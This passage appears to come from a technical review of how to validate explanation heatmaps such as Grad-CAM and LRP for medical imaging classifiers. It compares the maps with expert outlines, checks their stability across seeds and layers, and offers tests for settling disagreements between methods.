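We would expect a grid that is too coarse to produce this pattern by size and shape, but the pattern doesn't prove that the grid is the cause. Small findings are also harder for a network to recognise, and if the network misses a lesion, the map has nothing to mark. The link with confidence suggests that this happened at least some of the time. A map could also score badly because the network used a real clue outside the outline, such as a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The benchmark therefore gives a good reason not to use these maps to outline disease, but weaker evidence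 about how faithfully they explain the network.

*MedicalPatchNet* describes a network for chest X-rays whose explanations are based on patches of the image. The paper uses the same expert annotations and compares the network's hit rates with those of radiologists. The researchers first checked that the network classified about as well as an ordinary one. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation of positive and negative cases, was 0.907 for their network and 0.908 for the ordinary one. Since neither network was much better at finding disease, differences between their maps are easier to interpret.

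Results on lung scans look much better. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM had an average IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines on 912 images. The map's peak fell inside the outline in 91% of cases, which leaves about 80 images where it fell outside. Yet the paper reports only three to five lesions that the maps missed or hardly highlighted, typically nodules under 3 millimetres or with low contrast, so a lesion can evidently count as highlighted without containing the peak. That is acceptable for drawing a radiologist's attention to an area but not for choosing where to take a biopsy.

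The same study had three radiologists read each scan without the map and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Since the map always came second, some of the improvement could be due to reading the scan a second time.

For the leukaemia networks, Sadafi and colleagues compared the maps with an expert's markings on a small number of cells. All four methods agreed with the expert on some cells and marked different regions on others. In one dataset, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the image border instead of the white blood cell, although removing that cell clearly lowered accuracy in the retraining test. This drop in accuracy supports the expert's markings over the Grad-CAM maps. Without the retraining test, one couldn't have ruled out that the network relied on something at the border.

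### Repeating the map across seeds, layers and methods

A single map doesn't show how much of it would stay the same after a reasonable change in the procedure. The easiest check is to repeat any random step in the method, such as the noise in SmoothGrad or the shuffles in dCAM. If two runs on the same network and input differ, the differences come from the procedure, and more samples should reduce them.

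Networks trained with different seeds may use different evidence, as with the French news classifiers, and each map may be right about its own network. Wilfling and colleagues trained five networks for every setting and found that scores for Grad-CAM++ were particularly unstable. Such variation limits conclusions about the task in general, but it doesn't show that the map of the network in use is wrong.

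Repeating a map at several layers can reveal where a method stops working. *XRelevanceCAM* compares class activation maps with clinicians' outlines in microscope images taken inside the body. The methods performed similarly at deep layers and differed most at shallow ones. At the first layer, the new method's overlap with the outlines (IoU) was up to 10 percentage points, or 56%, higher than Relevance-CAM's, which implies scores of about 28% and 18%. Both are low, so the first layer's finer grid was still a poor guide to the tissue the clinicians had marked.

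When a shallow map and a deep map disagree, it helps to sum the shallow map's values within each cell of the deep map. If the totals match the deep map's values, the shallow map only divides the same evidence more finely. If they don't, the difference may come from the layers in between, overlapping receptive fields or a method unsuited to shallow layers.

Comparisons between methods are harder to interpret. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and conclude that some disagreement is unavoidable. They also say that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually the wrong question. That is true of many disagreements, but not all.

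In the toy network, gradient times input divides the first cell's 5 units as (4.5, 0.5), and the z-plus rule divides them as (4, 1). Neither is an error, and the two methods agree once we sum over the cell. But gradient times input gives the last cell 0, while Grad-CAM gives it half of the total. Summing doesn't remove this difference, and deleting inputs 7 and 8 shows that Grad-CAM is wrong. So maps should agree at the resolution the reader will use, and finer disagreement matters only if the reader needs the finer detail.

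Agreement between methods can also be very weak evidence. Wilfling and colleagues found that Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM gave very similar results. Both of the network types they used end in global average pooling, which makes the three formulas give the same map at the last layer, so the agreement is no more informative than running Grad-CAM three times. Agreement between methods that work differently, such as LRP and patch removal, is better evidence.

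When two maps mark different regions, a useful test is to remove each region separately, then both together. If only one removal lowers the score, the map that marked the other region is probably wrong. If neither removal alone lowers the score but removing both lowers it sharply, the regions contain duplicate evidence and each map marks one copy.
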